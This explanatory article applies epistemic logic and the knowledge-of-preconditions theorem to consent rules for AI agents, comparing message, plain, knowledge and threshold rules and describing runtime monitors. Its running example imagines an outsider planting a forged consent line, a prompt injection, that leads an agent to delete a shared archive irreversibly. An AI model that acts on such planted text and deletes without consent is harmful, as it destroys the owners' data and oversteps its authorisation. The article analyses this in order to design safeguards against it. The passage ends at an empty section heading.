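# Requiring an AI agent to know that consent was given before it acts

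## What does it mean to require that an agent know consent was given?

A consent requirement is a rule that permits an action only if a particular person has agreed to it. Such rules have long applied to hospitals and banks, and they now also apply to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send email, move money or delete files on someone's behalf. A typical example is the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents. Before any change to the booking database, the agent must list the details and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed".

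When one customer is typing into one chat window, it is clear enough what it means for the agent to know that consent was given. It is harder when the person whose consent matters is somewhere else and the agent has only messages and records. A record may be forged or out of date. Consent rules for agents need to draw on both philosophy, where people have argued for decades about what consent is, and computer science, which has an exact theory of what a machine with partial information can know.

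### Ana, Ben and the archive

Suppose Ana and Ben own a photo archive together. Ana's assistant, an AI agent, has access to the archive but may delete it only if Ben has consented. Ana asks the assistant to free up storage and leaves it to work. The assistant finds a line about the archive in a shared notes file: "Ben says yes."

At least three different histories could have put exactly the same line in the file. In the genuine run, Ben told Ana that the archive could be deleted, and Ana wrote it down. In the forged run, Ben has never heard of the plan, and an outsider planted the line to get the archive deleted. This is a case of prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads in order to change what it does. In the withdrawn run, Ben agreed and Ana wrote it down, but while the assistant was working, Ben phoned Ana and withdrew his consent, and the assistant has received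 no information about the call.

The line is a consent message, which is text in an agent's input that states or implies that someone consented. Whether the assistant may act on it depends on exactly what the rule requires, and explaining that takes some vocabulary.

### What the assistant can know

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an environment in which the tools run, and a context window. At each step, the model proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "delete" and the archive's number. The environment executes the call and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that the model's reasoning, however long, has outside effects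 only through these calls. A rule about deleting therefore has to specify when the delete call may go through.

The theory of knowledge comes from the study of distributed systems, which are networks of computers that each have only partial information about the whole. In the version in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016), a run is one complete possible history of everything relevant. For the archive, that includes Ben's phone calls as well as the assistant's files. A system is the set of all runs possible under given assumptions. At each moment of a run, the agent has a local state, which is the information available to it when it chooses an action. The assistant's local state is its context plus anything else its software consults before choosing. It doesn't include an edit log that the assistant could open but hasn't. Two moments, in the same run or in different ones,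 are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same at both.

Knowledge then has a short definition. An agent knows a fact at a moment if the fact holds at every moment it cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, with R for the system and rᵢ(t) for the local state of agent i at time t of run r:

Kᵢφ holds at (r, t) in R exactly when φ holds at every (r′, t′) in R with r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t).

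When the assistant has read "Ben says yes" and is about to choose, its local state is the same in the genuine, forged and withdrawn runs, but Ben's consent is in force only in the genuine run. So in a system that contains all three runs, the assistant does not know that consent is in force, even in the genuine run, where deleting would have been fine.

That may look odd, but an example from Moses makes it less so. Four agents in a row each hold a number, and Agent 1 must print the largest and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives a message that Agent 2 holds 100, which is the maximum. But Agent 1 would have received the same message if Agent 3 had held 150, and then printing 100 would have been a mistake. Agent 1 therefore has the right answer without knowing that it is right, and the assistant in the genuine run is in the same position.

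Knowledge in this sense implies truth. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The actual moment is itself one of these, so anything the agent knows is true at that moment. Saying "the assistant knew that Ben consented, but Ben had not" is therefore a contradiction, although the assistant could have been confident that Ben consented when he had not.

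The definition also doesn't depend on whether language models have minds, because an outside observer ascribes the knowledge by comparing runs. Moses applies it to the switch of a bed lamp, which in the OFF position can be said to know that the lamp is not lit. In the ON position, it knows that the lamp is shining only if no run in the system contains a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord. The "knower" also doesn't have to work out what it knows. Asking the assistant whether it is sure would not help here, since its answer would rest on the same text in all three runs.

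What an agent knows depends on which runs the system includes. Moses describes a run in which Alice sends Bob a message and it arrives one step later. Alice knows that it has arrived if delivery always takes exactly one step, but not if messages can get lost. The run itself is the same in both cases; only the other possible runs differ. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* makes the general point that whether an agent knows something cannot always be determined from its local state alone. In the archive example, the system would not include the forged run if only Ana could write to the notes file and she always wrote truthfully. If Ben also had no way to change his mind, the system would not include the withdrawn run either, and the assistant would then know of Ben's consent from reading "Ben says yes".

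This makes the definition both strict and easy to abuse. A designer can certify that the agent knows almost anything by leaving out the runs that would show otherwise, and what the agent knows is guaranteed to be true only in histories the system includes. If the designer assumes that no outsider can plant the line and one does, then what the assistant "knew" under the designer's model was false.

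People make a similar choice, without stating it, when they talk about knowledge in everyday life. In *Proper address and epistemic conditions for acting on sexual consent*, Steglich-Petersen and Munch report the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's point that if I let you stay in my house, you can know that I consent, although I might have changed my mind in the last few minutes. Most people would agree. Under the runs definition, they are leaving the run in which I change my mind out of the system. That may be reasonable for a house guest. Whether it is acceptable before an irreversible deletion is a separate question, which someone has to answer in order to apply the definition.

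### The act, the message and the permission now

"Consent was given" can refer to three things in the story: Ben's act of consenting, the message that reports it, and the consent being in force when the assistant is about to delete. All three are present in the genuine run, which is probably why people who write rules so often treat them as one. In the forged run, there is a message but Ben never consented. In the withdrawn run, Ben consented and the message reported it, but the consent is no longer in force. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers*, discussed below, describes a case in which an email granting permission is caught by a spam filter, so the consenter has done everything on their side but the recipient has no message.

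Philosophers disagree about what the act of consenting consists in. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes the two main views. On the mental state view, Ben consents by forming a certain mental state, such as waiving his claim that the others leave the archive alone, and any message merely informs them that he has already consented. On the behavioral view, Ben must also communicate this, or at least try to. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, goes further, arguing that communicating consent is ordinarily enough, whatever the consenter privately intended, because other people have to be able to tell whether they have permission. Steglich-Petersen and Munch add that the communication must be properly addressed to the person who receives the permission, so a yes that Ben muttered to a neighbor might not count.

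The communicative views make Ben's own communication part of the act of consenting, so the line "Ben says yes" is not consent by itself. When an outsider plants that line, nobody has communicated Ben's consent, and the forged run contains no consent on any of these views. The choice between the views matters in borderline cases, such as one where Ben has made up his mind and told no one. It doesn't affect the archive case, because in the genuine run Ben agreed and said so to Ana.

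The distinction between consent and the evidence for it also affects blame. Bolinger reports that, according to defenders of the mental state view, if you have silently consented to my borrowing your mug, I do nothing impermissible by taking it, but I am blameworthy if I had no good reason to think you agreed. Alexander Guerrero defends the converse, according to *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero* (2019), that someone who justifiably but mistakenly believes another person has consented may act wrongly without being culpable. So if the assistant deletes the archive in the forged run, Ben suffers the same wrong however convincing the forgery was, and the forgery affects only who is to blame.

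Guerrero also holds that to know that someone consents is to know that they consent at present. Under the runs definition, if the forged run is removed from the system and the other two are kept, the assistant knows that Ben consented at some point, because he did in both remaining runs. It still does not know that his consent is in force. A rule that requires the agent to "know consent was given" could mean either kind of knowledge, and for an act like deletion, the rule protects Ben only if it requires the agent to know that his consent is still in force. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents agent products in which an approval stayed in effect after the facts it depended on had changed.

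### Four rules that sound alike

An instruction such as "delete only with Ben's consent" could mean any of four things.

- The message rule requires that a consent message appear before the action.
- The plain rule requires that consent in fact hold whenever the agent performs the action.
- The knowledge rule requires that the agent know that consent holds whenever it performs the action.
- The threshold rule requires that consent hold with at least a stated probability when the agent performs the action.

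To compare them, suppose the assistant deletes the archive in all three runs. Suppose also that Ben's consent is in force on 97 of every 100 occasions when the assistant's context looks exactly like this, and that the threshold rule requires 95%.

| Rule | Genuine run | Forged run | Withdrawn run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message rule | kept | kept | kept |
| Plain rule | kept | broken | broken |
| Knowledge rule | broken | broken | broken |
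| Threshold rule (95%) | kept | kept | kept |

Only the plain rule gives different verdicts in different columns. The other rules depend on the assistant's local state and on facts about the whole system, both of which are the same in all three runs. The plain rule depends on whether Ben consented. This makes it attractive, because Ben's consent is what everyone cares about, but it also means that the assistant keeps the rule by luck in the genuine run.

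The message rule and the threshold rule agree in the table, but with a stricter threshold of 99%, the assistant would break the threshold rule in all three runs while still following the message rule. Even at 99.9%, the threshold rule would differ from the knowledge rule, because a single forged run in the system, however rare, prevents the assistant from knowing that consent was given.

An agent can also know a fact without receiving a message that states it, so the knowledge rule can allow an action that the message rule forbids. In a variant of Moses's number puzzle, all agents start together, each message takes one tick of the clock, and agents pass on only values larger than any they have already sent. Agent 1 hears "100" at time 1 and then nothing. If it knows that no agent is more than three steps away, then at time 3 it knows that 100 is the maximum because no further message has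 arrived. Similarly, if the archive's storage service offered the delete tool only while both owners' consent was in force, the assistant would know from the tool's presence that both had consented. A message rule would still forbid the deletion because the assistant had received no note.

### Why a rule about order cannot do the job

Engineers who build safeguards for agents mostly write rules about the order of events, and with good reason: a program can check them. Xiao and colleagues express "no refund before a policy check" in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. Carried over to the archive, the message rule becomes

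(¬delete U message) ∨ G ¬delete

where U stands for "until" and G for "always": either no deletion happens until a consent message has appeared, or no deletion ever happens. Their software blocks any tool call that would break such a rule. On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, it raised the share of forbidden tasks that were correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks hardly moved (91% to 90%). So rules of this kind work well for what they cover. Xiao and colleagues also state the limit, which is that their checks reach only what the structure of the tool calls exposes.

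Some systems can also check facts outside the history of calls. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a rule can look up whether a refund is going to the payment method that the customer originally used. With a trustworthy record of Ben's current consent, a similar lookup could make it possible to write the plain rule in the notation too, as G(delete → consent).

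An order rule is what *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) calls a trace property, meaning that one can decide whether a run satisfies it by looking at that run alone. Whether a run satisfies the knowledge rule also depends on which other runs the system contains. If the system contains the forged run, the assistant breaks the knowledge rule in the genuine run, which ends with the deletion. If the system contains no forged or withdrawn runs, the assistant keeps the rule in that same run. So no test of the run alone can give the right verdict in both cases, however many events the test covers.

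There is a partial way around this. Once the system is fixed, someone can work out in which local states the agent knows that consent was given, and write an ordinary rule that names those states, such as "delete only after a note from a file that Ana alone can edit". *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* gives a small example in which an agent's local state includes the value of x, so testing whether x is 0 is equivalent to testing whether the agent knows that x is 0. But the ordinary rule is only as reliable as the assumptions that went into the system. If a second person gets editing rights to Ana's file, the agent can still follow the rule, but a note from the file no longer lets it know that consent was given.

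The knowledge rule applies to pairs of moments. If the assistant deletes at one moment, Ben's consent must be in force at every moment of any run where the assistant's local state is the same. A requirement like this, on a set of runs taken together, is a hyperproperty. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses an agent's knowledge this way, as the absence of any indistinguishable run in which the fact fails. One such possible run is enough to break the rule. Because the forged run is possible, a deletion in the genuine run violates the rule even if nobody ever touches Ana's notes.

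## How did the study of what an agent must know before acting begin?

The question of what an agent must know before it acts first came up in AI in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were developing a logic in which a program could prove what an action would bring about. In this logic, a program can prove that dialing a safe's combination will open the safe, but the proof doesn't help someone who doesn't know the combination. Robert Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, credits them as the first AI researchers to notice this.

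McCarthy and Hayes represented what a person must know to open a safe by adding a term for the person's idea of the combination. A person presumably knows their own idea of the combination, so they can dial it. If that idea is correct, dialing it will open the safe, so the person can open the safe.

Moore objected that, by McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning, anyone who knows how to work a dial can open a safe, whether or not they know the combination. Suppose the combination is 11L-22R-33L. Anyone who knows how to work a dial can dial 11L-22R-33L, and doing so opens the safe. "Dial the combination" and "dial 11L-22R-33L" describe the same movements, and the reasoning does not require the person to know that they are the same.

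Moore also found the new term clumsy. McCarthy and Hayes would have preferred one general term for a person's idea of anything, but in their logic, equal things could replace each other everywhere. If two safes had the same combination, a person's idea of the first combination would be their idea of the second, even if they had only ever opened the first. So they needed a separate term for each kind of idea, such as ideas of combinations or ideas of phone numbers.

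### One principle in place of a list

Most planning programs of the 1970s were designed on the assumption that they had all the relevant information about their situation. STRIPS, a well-known one from 1971, described each action with three lists: what must be true beforehand, what may stop being true, and what becomes true. For a robot to push an object from one place to another, for example, the robot and the object must both be at the first place. The obvious way to handle the safe in such a program is to add "the agent knows the combination" to the first list.

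Moore rejected this approach as too specific. Opening a safe requires knowing its combination, calling someone requires knowing their phone number, and pushing a block somewhere requires knowing where that is. Listing these requirements separately for each action doesn't explain why they look so similar. In Moore's analysis, all three are cases of knowing what action to take. An agent can know that dialing the combination would open the safe without knowing which way to turn the dial.

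One principle replaces the list. An agent that knows how to do a kind of thing in general knows how to do it in a particular case if it knows which objects are involved. For example, someone who can dial combinations knows how to dial the one for a particular safe if they know which combination and which safe are involved. The designer doesn't have to write any knowledge requirement into the description of dialing, because the requirement follows from the principle.

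For some actions, the principle can be applied only once the action has been defined. A robot that is to put block B on block C must know where both blocks are, although "put B on C" doesn't mention their locations. Moore defines the action as moving the hand to B's location, grasping B, moving the hand to the top of C, and then letting go. Because this definition includes the locations, the robot's need to know them follows from the principle and doesn't have to be listed separately.

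Moore admits that skills don't fit this account. Someone could know all about piano technique and still be unable to play for lack of practice. Moore therefore counts a skill as a physical precondition, like having a free hand. Singh, in *Know-How*, finds Moore's analysis useful and sees deep connections between knowing how to do something and knowing facts. But Singh argues that know-how can't be trivially reduced to knowledge of facts and needs its own theory. This distinction matters less for consent, because whether Ben has agreed is a fact.

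### Possible worlds and the actions that connect them

Moore presented the theory in a 1977 conference paper, in the thesis that the research institute SRI International issued in 1980, and in a 1985 book chapter, *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*. In the chapter, Moore writes that an agent with incomplete knowledge must consider whether it has all the information its plan requires, and must be able to reason about how to get what it lacks.

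Moore took his account of knowledge from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who held that a person knows that P if P is true in every possible world compatible with what that person knows. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, in the tutorial *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, concede that this looks circular. The definition provides a model for reasoning about knowledge, but nobody can use it to work out what someone knows in an actual situation. The runs definition from the previous section is a special case that avoids the circularity because it defines compatibility by the agent's local state.

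The two versions also differ on ignorance. Moore holds that people can fail to know something without knowing that they don't know it. If John wrongly believes that P, he doesn't know that P, but he is unlikely to know that he doesn't. Under the runs definition, an agent that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't. The assistant that has read "Ben says yes" doesn't know that Ben consented. The same is true at every moment when its local state is the same, so it knows that it doesn't know. This holds even if a forgery has fooled it, because knowledge in this sense doesn't depend on what the assistant would answer.

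Moore's own contribution was to treat the possible worlds as the situations before and after actions, so that one structure could represent both what an agent knows and what its actions do. Let K(A, w, w′) mean that world w′ is compatible with what agent A knows in w, and let R(e, w, w′) mean that event e leads from w to w′. In world w₀, A knows that doing a certain action will bring about P when

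∀w₁ [K(A, w₀, w₁) → ∃w₂ (R(A does the action, w₁, w₂) ∧ P is true in w₂)].

In other words, whichever of the compatible worlds is the real one, the action is possible there and leads to P.

Moore then defines ability for simple actions. An agent can achieve P by doing an action if the agent knows what action the description refers to and knows that doing it will result in P. Under this definition, we can no longer conclude that someone who doesn't know a safe's combination is able to open it just because they know that dialing the combination would work. They don't know what action "dial the combination" refers to, and although they know what action "dial 11L-22R-33L" refers to, they don't know that it would open the safe.

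Before starting a longer plan, the agent has to know what to do first, and to know that at each later step it will know what to do next. Requiring it to know every step at the start would be too strict. Suppose John knows that the only thing written on a piece of paper is the combination of the safe in front of him. He can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialing, although he doesn't yet know what he will dial. If a plan has a branch, "if P, do this, otherwise do that", then when the agent reaches the branch it must know whether P is true.

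Reading the paper changes what John knows by ruling out worlds. After any action, the worlds compatible with what he knows are results of that action in worlds that were compatible before. If the action also reveals something, only the worlds that agree with it remain. Trial and error also rules out worlds. If John dials a combination he isn't sure of and the safe opens, he can rule out the worlds in which that combination was wrong. But reading the paper helps John only because he already knows that the combination on it is right. If it might be last year's, he can read it and still not know what to dial.

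### Plans that involve other people

Moore's theory covered plans with branches and loops, but it was mainly about one agent carrying out its own plan. Morgenstern's *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (1987) extended it to plans that involve several agents. Such a plan can include asking for information, so an agent who doesn't know the combination may still have a workable plan if it knows somebody who will provide it. Morgenstern also spelled out what agents need to know for a whole plan. They need a recipe for each act that isn't basic, and they must be able to identify the things the act involves. What they need to know for a complex act derives from what they need to know for its parts.

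Plans often leave choices to whoever carries them out, as Ana's instruction to free up storage does. Davis developed a theory of such plans in 1994, and Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues independently developed a very similar one in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (2000). Both theories distinguish between smart and dumb executors. Suppose one door hides a treasure and another hides a monster, and the plan is to look through a window in one of the doors and then pick the door that leads to the treasure. A smart executor uses what it saw to choose, while a dumb executor picks arbitrarily wherever the plan leaves a choice. A dumb executor therefore knows how to carry out a plan only if every choice would work.

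Loops were a weak point in the earlier theories. Lespérance and colleagues point out that neither Moore's axioms nor Morgenstern's rule out an agent's "knowing how" to complete a loop that never ends. They think Davis's account probably gets this right, but Davis gave no examples. Their test case is an agent that wants to cut down a tree but doesn't know how many chops it will take. The agent is able to do this if it can check whether the tree is down, since it can alternate between checking and chopping. Without a way to check, it isn't able to, even though enough chops would fell the tree, because it would never know when it had finished.

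They also use the dumb executor to explain delegation. One agent can devise a plan, check that another agent could carry it out blindly, and hand it over. The second agent doesn't have to know that it can carry out the plan, because it can trust the first.

*The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* (Karen Lochbaum, 1995) applied these ideas to conversation. In one recorded dialogue, an expert tells an apprentice to remove the flywheel of an air compressor. The apprentice asks how, and later asks where the second screw is. Lochbaum explains that the apprentice asks the first question because they need a recipe for the action, and the second because they need to identify an object. What counts as identifying something depends on the purpose. To send a letter to John's house, you need its postal address, but to visit him, it may be enough to know that it is the only yellow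 house on Cherry Street.

Lochbaum states these requirements in terms of belief, however, because agents can be wrong. The apprentice's beliefs must be correct for the work to succeed, but Lochbaum thinks it is too much to require people working together to know their recipes and objects before they can have a plan at all. This seems right for explaining dialogue. A theory of why people ask questions has to allow for an apprentice who doesn't ask about a second screw because they are wrongly convinced that there is only one.

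### Knowing enough to succeed and knowing enough to be permitted

In the introduction to the thesis, Moore lists ability ("John can do...") and permissibility ("John may do...") as separate problems that AI had hardly touched. The theory addresses ability. One of Moore's examples, knowing a password in order to get into a computer, shows how the two differ. If a colleague has forgotten the password and someone else finds it on the colleague's desk, the finder knows enough to log in but may have no right to. The colleague still has that right without knowing enough to use it.

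The assistant with access to the photo archive is like the person who found the password. It has the delete tool and the archive's number, so it knows which action "delete the archive" refers to, and it knows that deleting the archive will free up storage. By Moore's definition, it can therefore free up storage by deleting the archive. This is true in the genuine, forged and withdrawn runs, so the assistant's ability doesn't depend on whether Ben agreed.

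Acting without the relevant knowledge also has different consequences in the two cases. If John dials a wrong combination, the safe stays shut, so he learns that the combination was wrong and can try another. If the assistant deletes the archive without Ben's consent, the deletion works exactly as it would have with his consent. In Moore's account, an agent that doesn't know a fact still doesn't know it after an action that reveals nothing about it, so the assistant can't find out whether it had permission by deleting the archive.

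One might try to bring permission into Moore's theory by making it part of the goal. Suppose the assistant's goal is for the archive to be gone and for Ben's consent to have been in force when it was removed. To be able to achieve this goal by deleting the archive, the assistant must know that deleting it would achieve the goal, so it must know that Ben's consent is in force. Similarly, if Ana gives the assistant the plan "if Ben consents, delete the archive; otherwise leave it alone," the assistant knows how to carry it out only if it knows whether Ben consents.

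This produces the right knowledge requirement, but only as a condition on ability. An assistant that doesn't know whether Ben consents isn't able, in Moore's sense, to carry out Ana's plan. It can still delete the archive, and the theory doesn't forbid this, so the prohibition has to come from the consent rule.

Much of the theory remains useful once there is such a rule. The possible-worlds account applies just as well to Ben's consent as to a combination, provided someone specifies which worlds the agent's evidence leaves open. An assistant that doesn't know whether Ben consents can also plan to find out before it acts, much as John plans to read the paper before he dials.

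Lochbaum's switch from knowledge to belief is harder to apply here, because if the rule required only that the assistant believe Ben had consented, a convincing forgery would make the deletion permissible. Delegation applies only in part. The assistant can carry out Ana's plan without checking that it will work. But under the runs definition, receiving the plan gives the assistant knowledge of Ben's consent only if Ben has consented in every run in which Ana hands over such a plan.

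Moore's principle about identifying actions and objects made a list of knowledge requirements unnecessary, because an agent that doesn't know the combination doesn't know what to do. The principle implies nothing about consent, because an agent can know exactly how to delete the archive without knowing about Ben's consent. A designer could add "the agent knows that Ben consents" to the description of deleting, but Moore wanted to eliminate such entries. The designer could instead derive the requirement from a principle that Moses later proved: if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must know that it holds whenever it performs the action.

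## Why does a rule about consent become a rule about knowledge?

Moses presented this result at a conference in 2015, published it in 2016 and called it the knowledge of preconditions principle. One example is a bank whose cash machines may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty of money and asks for a modest sum, but the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank that day, so it does not pay her.

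The bank's rule is about Alice's account and doesn't mention what the machine knows. The machine still has to refuse her while the line is down, because it would have the same information if a customer with an empty account made the same request. If it pays Alice, it would pay that customer too.

### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, a *necessary condition* for an action is a fact that holds in every run of the system whenever the agent performs the action. For example, having enough money is a necessary condition for a payment if no run contains a payment to a customer without it. A *conscious action* is one that the agent's local state completely determines, so if the local state is the same at two moments, the agent performs the action at both or at neither. This doesn't require awareness. A ten-line program that follows fixed instructions and gets a turn at every tick of the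 clock performs only conscious actions.

In these terms, the theorem is:

If a condition is necessary for an agent to perform a conscious action in a given system, then the agent must also know that the condition holds when it performs the action. So if consent is a necessary condition, the agent must know that consent was given.

If the bank's rule holds in every run, the machine never pays a customer without knowing that the customer has enough money. To prove this, suppose the machine does pay without knowing. By the definition of knowledge, the system contains another moment at which the machine's local state is the same but the customer doesn't have enough money. Paying is a conscious action, so the machine pays at that moment too. That payment violates the bank's rule that having enough money is a necessary condition for payment.

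The same steps work for Ana's assistant. Suppose it deletes the archive in the genuine run after reading "Ben says yes", and the system also contains the forged run. The assistant's local state is the same in both runs. If deleting is a conscious action, the assistant also deletes the archive in the forged run, where Ben never agreed. So if the assistant deletes only with Ben's consent in every run, it must know that he consents whenever it deletes.

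The proof doesn't depend on how the agents communicate, how long messages take or what the action is. Moses applies the theorem to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh. The cell that fires the sting must have information that distinguishes the jellyfish's body from everything else. He also applies it to a legal system that jails only people who committed the crime, where the judge must know that the defendant did it. Real judges often don't know this in the strict sense, so the theorem implies that the legal system could jail an innocent person, even if it never has.

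*Fire!* (2021), a paper on coordinating computers when some of them fail, recommends using the theorem this way round to prove that a protocol is incorrect. In one standard problem, a group of computers must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1, and at least one of them must have started with that value. A computer that settles on 0 must therefore know that some computer started with 0. A protocol is incorrect if it ever lets a computer settle on 0 without knowing this. A reviewer can examine Ana's assistant in the same way, without waiting for an actual forgery. If the assistant deletes in a local state that a forgery could also produce, it doesn't obey the consent rule.

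### The lucky run

The theorem leads from the plain rule to the knowledge rule. The other direction is easier, because whatever an agent knows is true. If the assistant deletes only when it knows that Ben's consent is in force, then his consent is in force whenever it deletes. So for conscious actions, a system obeys the plain rule in all its runs exactly when it obeys the knowledge rule in all its runs:

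does(delete) → consent, at every moment of every run,

if and only if

does(delete) → K(consent), at every moment of every run.

The equivalence holds only for whole systems. In a single run, an assistant can follow the plain rule and break the knowledge rule, as it does in the genuine run in the earlier table. That assistant deletes in all three runs, so its system as a whole breaks both rules.

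Within one run, the assistant can keep the plain rule by luck while breaking the knowledge rule. Suppose Ben tells Ana on the phone that the archive can go, and Ana doesn't write it down. An outsider who doesn't know about the call plants the line "Ben says yes" in the notes file, and the assistant reads it and deletes the archive. The assistant kept the plain rule because Ben had in fact consented. It broke the knowledge rule because its local state was the same as in the forged run, where he hadn't. If deleting is a conscious action, any system that contains a lucky run like this one also contains a run in which the assistant deletes against Ben's wishes. Even if Ben wanted every deletion in an agent's log, the log can't rule out that other run, so checking an agent from its log is a separate problem.

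Because the two rules are equivalent, a developer who chooses the plain rule because the knowledge rule looks harsher will not avoid the refusal in the genuine run, where Ben agreed and nobody would have complained. An assistant that sees only the notes file cannot delete in that run and still obey the plain rule in every run. The plain rule is therefore enough to prevent the deletion, just as the bank's rule about balances was enough to leave Alice without cash.

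A developer who finds this too restrictive can change the system, for example by locking the notes file so that the forged run becomes impossible, or can give the assistant more information before it chooses. The developer can also require the rule to hold only with high probability instead of in every run, which needs a different theorem. An assistant that never deletes anything obeys both rules, so neither rule ensures that an agent is useful. Moses divides the engineering work into getting the necessary information to the agent and making sure the agent detects that it has it. The second task is easy to overlook. An assistant might have proof of Ben's consent in its context and still leave the archive alone because its program doesn't recognize the proof.

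In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) used nearly the same argument to build a gate for language-model agents. In their test, three models read a security advisory and filled in a record with five fields, and a fixed policy turned the record into an action, such as patching at once. If a field was unresolved, the gate tried every possible value and authorized an action only if the policy gave the same action each time. Shan and colleagues prove that if two possible values lead to different actions, no deterministic gate can safely choose either action. The cash machine has the same problem, with possible runs instead of possible records.

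In the test, 12 of the 36 cases should have ended without any action. When every disagreement among the models left the field unresolved, the gate wrongly authorized an action in none of those 12 and acted in 17 of the other 24. When a majority vote settled each field first, it wrongly authorized an action in one of the 12 and acted in 20 of the 24. The numbers are small, but their direction is what one would expect from the theorem. Keeping more possibilities open prevents mistakes but also blocks some actions that would have been fine. Shan and colleagues exclude fabricated values from their guarantee, which is equivalent to leaving the forged run out of the system.

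### Does the proof work for a model that samples its output?

The proof relies on conscious actions, and a language model's actions usually aren't conscious if its local state is just its context. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software then typically draws one with a random number generator. So the assistant might call the delete tool in one run and ask Ana a question in another, even with exactly the same context.

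Switching off the random draw doesn't fully solve this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the software always chose Qwen3-8B's highest-scoring token. The model received the same prompt alone and in batches of several sizes, since servers often process many requests together. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output changed starting at the 58th token, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same output as the prompt alone. The experiment used one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that the same context can produce different outputs.

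The theorem fails without some replacement for conscious actions. For example, a random number generator could, by a coincidence built into the system, lead to "delete" only in runs where Ben had consented. The assistant would then obey the plain rule in every run while knowing nothing about Ben.

This argument adapts Moses's proof to exclude such coincidences. It is an inference from the theorem and isn't in the 2016 paper. Assume that sampling doesn't depend on hidden facts, meaning that the assistant can produce the same outputs whenever its local state is the same, whatever Ben has said or done. Suppose the assistant deletes the archive without knowing that Ben's consent is in force. Then the system contains another moment with the same local state at which his consent is not in force. The assistant might not delete anything in that run. But the delete call was a possible output there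 too, so the system also contains a run with the same history up to that moment in which the assistant does make the call. Because the history is the same, Ben's consent is still not in force when the assistant makes the call, and the assistant breaks the plain rule.

The delete call only has to be possible at both moments, not equally likely. If the assistant would delete in response to the forged line even once in ten thousand times, the system contains a run that breaks the rule.

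The lecture slides *Knowledge and Action in DA and BDA* (Moses, 2018) give a general version of this step. An action is *state-enabled* if, whenever an agent performs it in some local state, the agent could also perform it at any other moment when it is in that state, given the same history up to that moment. The slides state the theorem for state-enabled actions and any necessary condition, which is slightly too general. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) discusses an agent that performs one of two actions at random. One necessary condition for the first action is simply that the agent is performing it, but the agent can't know that this condition holds, because its local state is the same whichever action it draws.

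They call a fact *past-based* if the history up to the present moment settles it, and such facts avoid the problem. Whether Ben's consent is in force is past-based. A rule that also counted his approval the next morning would not be past-based, because that approval might depend on the deletion itself.

State-enabled actions also help when an agent has to wait for its turn. Moses notes that the 2016 theorem doesn't cover asynchronous systems, where an agent can't predict when its next turn will come, but that variants of the theorem do. An agent stuck in a queue may have the same local state as one whose turn has come, so its local state doesn't determine whether it acts now. For the action to be state-enabled, it's enough that the agent's turn could have come at either moment.

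The assumption about sampling could fail, at least in theory, because batching can let hidden facts affect an output. Ben might be using another agent on the same server, and his request might be batched with the assistant's and change a token. But this would save the plain rule only if it prevented the delete call in every run without consent, and no designer could count on that.

A check outside the assistant is a more practical exception. Suppose the storage service looks up Ben's current consent itself and rejects the delete call if he hasn't given it. The assistant can then make the call in the forged run without deleting anything, so the plain rule can hold for deletions even though the assistant doesn't know whether Ben agreed. The theorem now applies to the service, whose local state determines whether the deletion goes ahead, so the service must know that Ben consents. A designer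 can move the need for knowledge to another component, but some component that decides on the deletion has to meet it.

### What happens when the agent forgets

The theorem requires knowledge at the moment of the action, so having known earlier isn't enough. Suppose Ben confirms his consent to the assistant over a channel that only he can use. Hours later the context is full, and the software replaces the older part with a summary that includes the sentence "The owners are fine with the cleanup." If the same summary could also have come from a conversation in which the assistant read only a planted note, the assistant no longer knows that Ben consented. It must not delete the archive, although it was allowed to an hour ago and Ben hasn't changed his mind. A complete transcript on a disk doesn't help unless the software reads it.

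The possibility of forgetting can also keep an agent from knowing something in runs where it forgets nothing. Suppose Ben writes "I've changed my mind", and the software later drops that message from the context but keeps "Ben says yes". The assistant's local state may then be the same as in a run where Ben never changed his mind. If the system contains both runs, the assistant can't tell them apart, so it doesn't know that Ben's consent is in force even in the run where he never withdrew it.

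Moses calls a fact *stable* if it stays true once it is true, and says that an agent recalls a fact if its knowledge of the fact is stable. Remembering everything can take a lot of storage, but remembering one event takes a single bit, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The assistant's software could keep such a bit outside the conversation and set it when Ben's confirmation arrives. A sentence in a summary can replace the bit only if no planted text can lead to the same sentence. The bit preserves only the knowledge that Ben consented at some point, which is a stable fact. Memory alone can't preserve the assistant's knowledge that his consent is still in force, because that can stop being true.

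### When one agent acts on another's word

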